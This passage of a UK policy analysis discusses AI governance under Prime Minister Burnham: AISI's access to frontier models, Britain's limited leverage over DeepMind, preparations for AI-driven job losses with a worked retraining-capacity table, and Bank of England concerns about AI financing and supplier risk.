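The testing plan is the most relevant to Burnham. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. But this gave AISI no right to later models, and Anthropic reportedly withheld one.

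The declaration, by contrast, faded because it was voluntary and gave governments little reason to keep to it once their priorities changed. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance* described how governments' attention moved in 2025 from safety to innovation, sovereignty and competition.

The parts of Bletchley that lasted had staff, a budget and regular work. Before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted roughly this, saying that the summit would produce no regulatory framework but that the summit and the new institute could be important first steps. The Manchester Compact would be more likely to survive if it gave somebody a continuing job, such as collecting incident reports and publishing a summary every quarter. The United States opposes new institutions,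 but AISI already exists and could start doing this work for willing governments. Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

### How much influence Britain has

The optimists think Britain's influence comes from its expertise and its relations with other countries. Cavanaugh and Singer credit AISI with giving Britain some of the world's deepest AI expertise, and they see British chip start-ups such as Fractile and Olix as something to offer the US and China in return for access to AI. Chatham House argues in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and that Britain should help them do so.

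Others doubt that expertise is enough. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Google DeepMind, argued in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that regulation was urgent but that Europe would have to follow America's lead. The bluntest form of this argument is that a country without a leading AI laboratory cannot set terms for countries that have one. The American and Chinese governments can restrict their own companies, but Britain can only ask them to do so.

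Norway and Finland gathered more than 20 countries without a leading AI laboratory, but getting Washington to accept limits is harder. AISI's expertise is also less independent than it looks, because much of it comes from testing American models. If Jones is right about why Burnham stayed out of the Nordic initiative, access to those models was already limiting what Britain would ask for.

Google DeepMind complicates the argument because its headquarters are in London. Its founders started it there in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, but British employment, data protection and safety laws still apply to much of its work. In 2021 ministers also gained powers to review deals on national security grounds, including transfers of technology within a company. They might be able to use these powers if Google tried to move sensitive work abroad, but using them would start a serious dispute with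 Washington.

DeepMind is based in London, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns it. Alphabet controls DeepMind's budget and most of its computing power from California, and can decide when to release a model. The American government could put more pressure on Alphabet than Burnham could. DeepMind's location has not made it look to Britain for rules either, since its leadership joined the June call for a coalition led by the United States.

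Britain therefore has some power to set terms for DeepMind's London staff, but little to set them for the industry as a whole. Burnham may do best to use DeepMind for a demonstration. If Hassabis agreed to try out AISI's draft standards on an unreleased model, British negotiators could show other governments what the checks involved, how long they took and which secrets they exposed. The trial could begin in January and would need only the company's consent.

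## Preparing for job losses and financial disruption

Burnham's four guardrails do not mention jobs or financial markets, and a G20 agreement based on them would do little for people whose employers had replaced them with AI. The government's separate preparations for job losses consist mainly of research and training, while the Bank of England has begun to plan for specific failures in the financial system.

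Burnham also faced no questions on 30 November about the Milburn Review, a report on young people and work published two weeks earlier. Disability News Service's *Burnham avoids questions on Timms and Milburn reports* (2026) reports that Debbie Abrahams, chair of the Work and Pensions Committee, had not asked to take part in the session.

### Who is watching the labour market

Andrew Western, a DWP minister, set out the government's approach in two written answers in November. In the first, UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), he said research by the new AI Economics Institute would help the government respond to "labour market shocks". In the second, UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), he said the institute would study AI's effects on employment, productivity and living standards, including how these effects differ between regions and generations.

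The institute received £23 million in the October Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put spending on research into AI and jobs at £10 million a year, so the money should last a little over two years. The same package gave AISI an extra £120 million. Koopman's *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (2026) put the total at more than £600 million, so the institute's share was under 4 per cent. A small research budget doesn't prove that ministers are neglecting jobs, since economists cost less than laboratories, but the research will only be useful in a shock if somebody is ready to act on it.

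Responsibility for acting is less clear. Narayan leads on AI strategy, the DWP runs benefits and jobcentres, and the Treasury controls the money. Western did not say which of them would take charge if employers began cutting jobs quickly, or what rise in unemployment would lead to extra support. When an MP asked how the DWP was monitoring graduate and entry-level jobs, Western replied that the government was "actively monitoring" AI's impact, but named no measure it was using.

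The government already gets some early warning of job losses from redundancy notices. Employers who plan to make at least 20 people redundant at one workplace within 90 days must notify the government at least 30 days beforehand, or 45 days for 100 people or more. Officials could look for clusters of these notices in occupations whose tasks AI does well, but they would still miss smaller cuts and companies that stopped hiring.

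### What the figures show so far

British employment figures do not yet show a large effect from AI. Unemployment fell to 4.6 per cent in July to September, and employment rose by 155,000, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026). The Office for National Statistics cautioned that changes to its survey make short-term movements uncertain. Western said on 16 November that there was "little evidence" that employers were replacing workers with AI.

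Hiring looks weaker. Vacancies fell to 690,000 in August to October, their lowest since 2014 outside the pandemic, and a provisional estimate showed 34,000 fewer employees on payrolls in October (EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026)). An early effect of AI would probably appear in hiring, because an employer who expects AI to do more of the work next year might well leave a post empty before dismissing anyone.

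But the details point mostly to other causes. Vacancies fell mainly in small businesses, and The Irish Times' *UK unemployment falls to lowest in a year but vacancies slide* (2026) cited higher labour costs as a factor. Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026) reports that hospitality and retail lost 140,000 jobs in a year, and today's AI cannot clear tables or stack shelves. If AI were the main cause, the losses would probably be heaviest in offices and call centres.

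Young people need the closest attention. About a million are not in education, employment or training, and Britain has not had more since 2013. Vigar quoted Helen Gray, chief economist at the Learning and Work Institute, who said that three in four get little support because help is aimed at people on unemployment-related benefits. A graduate who lives with parents and cannot find a first job may therefore never go to a jobcentre. AI could worsen this problem for some time before officials could distinguish its effect from that of a weak job market.

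The Milburn Review proposes a local Youth Opportunity Service and guarantees of support and of education, training or work. It aims to cut the share of young people outside all three to 5 per cent, but estimates that its reforms would probably cut it only to about 6.8 per cent by 2036. *Alan Milburn grossly underestimates the problems that will be caused by AI* (Kemp, 2026), by the Liverpool Liberal Democrat Richard Kemp, argues that even this estimate is too optimistic about AI. A guarantee of work depends on employers having work to offer, and they may not have it throughout the next ten years.

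### Support for people who lose their jobs

People who lose their jobs to AI would rely on the same support as other unemployed people. Universal Credit pays a single person aged 25 or over about £425 a month, before any help with rent or children, and the first payment usually takes five weeks. People with savings above £16,000 cannot claim it, which could exclude an office worker with a decent redundancy payment, though someone who had paid enough National Insurance could get Jobseeker's Allowance for up to six months. Claims would also depend on the online services that the DWP had to close after the November attack.

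Training is easier to get. The AI Skills Boost offers free AI courses to every adult and aims to reach 10 million workers by 2030. The TechFirst programme is training more than 400,000 young people, and the government is developing AI placements and apprenticeships. In June it also launched a £200 million fund to help businesses train staff and adopt AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026).

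These programmes mostly help people to work with AI, which is more useful to an accounts clerk whose job is changing than to one whose job has gone. The business fund could even speed up some job losses, because companies that adopt AI successfully may need fewer staff. British companies that fell behind might lose more jobs to competitors, so this risk doesn't justify stopping the fund, but the government should plan for the jobs that adoption may remove as well as those it may protect.

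In a severe shock, ministers might introduce something like the Covid furlough scheme, which paid 80 per cent of wages up to a limit and cost about £70 billion. The Treasury designed it within days, so the lack of a published plan does not mean the government would do nothing. But furlough kept people employed in jobs that were expected to return. If AI had permanently replaced those jobs, the scheme would only postpone redundancies, and the money might be better spent on temporary income support while people retrained.

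### A worked example: administrative jobs

The 2021 census counted about 2.6 million people in administrative and secretarial jobs in England and Wales. Much of their work involves documents, records and correspondence, which AI handles well. The nearest existing scheme to help people change occupation is Skills Bootcamps, free courses in England that last up to 16 weeks. The previous government planned 64,000 places for 2024–25.

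The table compares the two under three falls in administrative jobs within a year, chosen as illustrations rather than forecasts. The assumptions are that the census figure still holds, there are still 64,000 places, nobody else uses them, none of the workers finds another job, and the national workforce is 36 million, including the unemployed.

| Assumed fall in jobs | People affected | People per training place | Unemployment rate, starting from 4.6% |
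|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52,000 | 0.8 | 4.7% |
| 5% | 130,000 | 2.0 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 260,000 | 4.1 | 5.3% |

A 10 per cent fall would leave retraining courses with room for only one displaced worker in four. The benefits system could probably cope, because unemployment would be 5.3 per cent, far below the 8.5 per cent Britain reached in 2011. Retraining therefore looks like the first part of the system to fail.

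The assumptions could make the result too high or too low. Some of the jobs would disappear through retirement, and many people would find work without retraining. But lorry drivers and builders use Skills Bootcamps too, and AI would be unlikely to affect only one occupation. The AI Skills Boost could take all 260,000 people, but a short course on using AI is a poor substitute for learning a new trade.

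### If AI shares fall

Job losses would follow if AI worked very well, while a financial shock could follow if AI companies earned much less than investors expect. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, said in November that AI investment could threaten financial stability if markets had overvalued the returns or if profits arrived late. He also said this investment was helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A crash would remove that help and reduce the value of pension savers' investments at the same time.

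The Bank of England's main concern is how companies are paying for AI. In the November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, its Financial Policy Committee called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a chip maker might invest in an AI company that then spends the money on the chip maker's products. This makes both companies look healthier, but it also makes them more likely to get into trouble together.

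Borrowing makes this more dangerous because, unlike money raised from shareholders, it must be repaid. If a borrower cannot repay, its lenders may have to sell other assets or cut lending to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. The Bank expects large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year and about 8 per cent of all bonds from financially strong companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

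British banks are in a fairly strong position. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) said a stress test had shown that banks could keep supporting the economy in conditions materially worse than expected. The government's finances are a bigger worry. The Bank warned that rising public debt around the world is "reducing the capacity of governments to respond to future shocks". Another furlough scheme might be hard to afford in the same year as a market crash.

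### If banks' AI suppliers fail

Banks also use AI, and many depend on the same few suppliers. If a widely used model gave faulty answers or went offline, several banks could lose the same service at once. Switching off a dangerous model, as in the Friday-night example, could have this effect even if every bank's own systems were working.

In January, the Commons Treasury Committee accused the financial authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under a regime that lets regulators set standards for companies the financial system depends on. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026).

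The Bank has since moved closer to what the MPs wanted. In May, it issued a joint statement with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, and in July it told firms to act on the statement (MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026)). The Bank also plans to consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risks. UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade body, said frontier AI could leave firms with less time to fix weaknesses.

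In October, the Bank of England was still considering whether to test AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). By late November, it had decided to include frontier AI threats in its 2027 test of operational resilience and was preparing an exercise in which the financial authorities would practise responding to several cyber incidents at once, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported. The government has not committed as definitely to rehearsing its response to job losses.

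An operational test shows whether banks could keep essential services such as payments running, but a capital test is needed to show whether they could absorb the losses from a collapse in AI shares and bonds. The 2025 capital test offers some reassurance, but AI companies have borrowed a great deal since then. The Bank could usefully test a scenario in which AI shares fall sharply, lenders take losses and a major AI supplier stops operating, because one event could cause all three.

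### How quickly change will come

Liz Kendall, the former Technology Secretary, thinks the government is neglecting the threat AI poses to jobs. In *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), published on the day of Burnham's warning, she wrote that jobs, rather than existential risk, were "arguably the more immediate and pressing concern". She added that Britain's service-led economy was more exposed to AI, and that AI had not been a top priority for the government so far. She was responsible for AI until July, so some of that criticism applies to her own time in office. She wants a named AI minister in every department and AI at the centre of Burnham's ten-year plan.

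Darren Jones made the economic case the same evening in a lecture published as *A modern Britain* (Jones, 2026). He cited Windfall Trust estimates that AI could affect between one and seven million British workers and cost up to £50 billion in lost tax and £20 billion in extra welfare. He also warned that some businesses were considering replacing people who have 10 to 15 years' experience with younger, cheaper staff who are better at using AI. Programmes for school leavers and graduates would not help the experienced workers who lost their jobs this way.

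The range is so wide that it mainly shows how uncertain the damage is. If the highest costs correspond to the seven-million case, the extra welfare comes to about £240 a month for each affected worker, well below the basic rate of Universal Credit. The estimate therefore presumably assumes that many of these workers would find other work or not qualify for benefits. Jones's point about tax is stronger. If British companies replaced staff with American AI services, the Treasury could lose income tax while much of the profit went abroad, leaving it with less money to help those who lost their jobs.

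Ministers are relying on the change being slower. Their employment policy is to monitor the effects of AI, train people and expect new jobs to replace many of the old ones, which fits the middle ground on AI in general that Narayan called for in Politics Home. Employment is still rising, and companies often take years to reorganise around a new technology. In an ordinary quarter, well over half a million people in Britain move straight from one job to another, so the labour market could absorb a gradual loss of administrative work.

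That argument depends on there being jobs to move to. There are about 2.4 unemployed people for every vacancy, and vacancies are falling. The figures support the view that change will be slower, but they are from the autumn, and AI agents can now do office tasks that they could not do a year ago. Ministers could keep their present policy but decide now what would make them change it. For example, a set rise in redundancies among office workers could automatically trigger funding for more training places. Burnham's ten-year plan would be an obvious place to publish that threshold.
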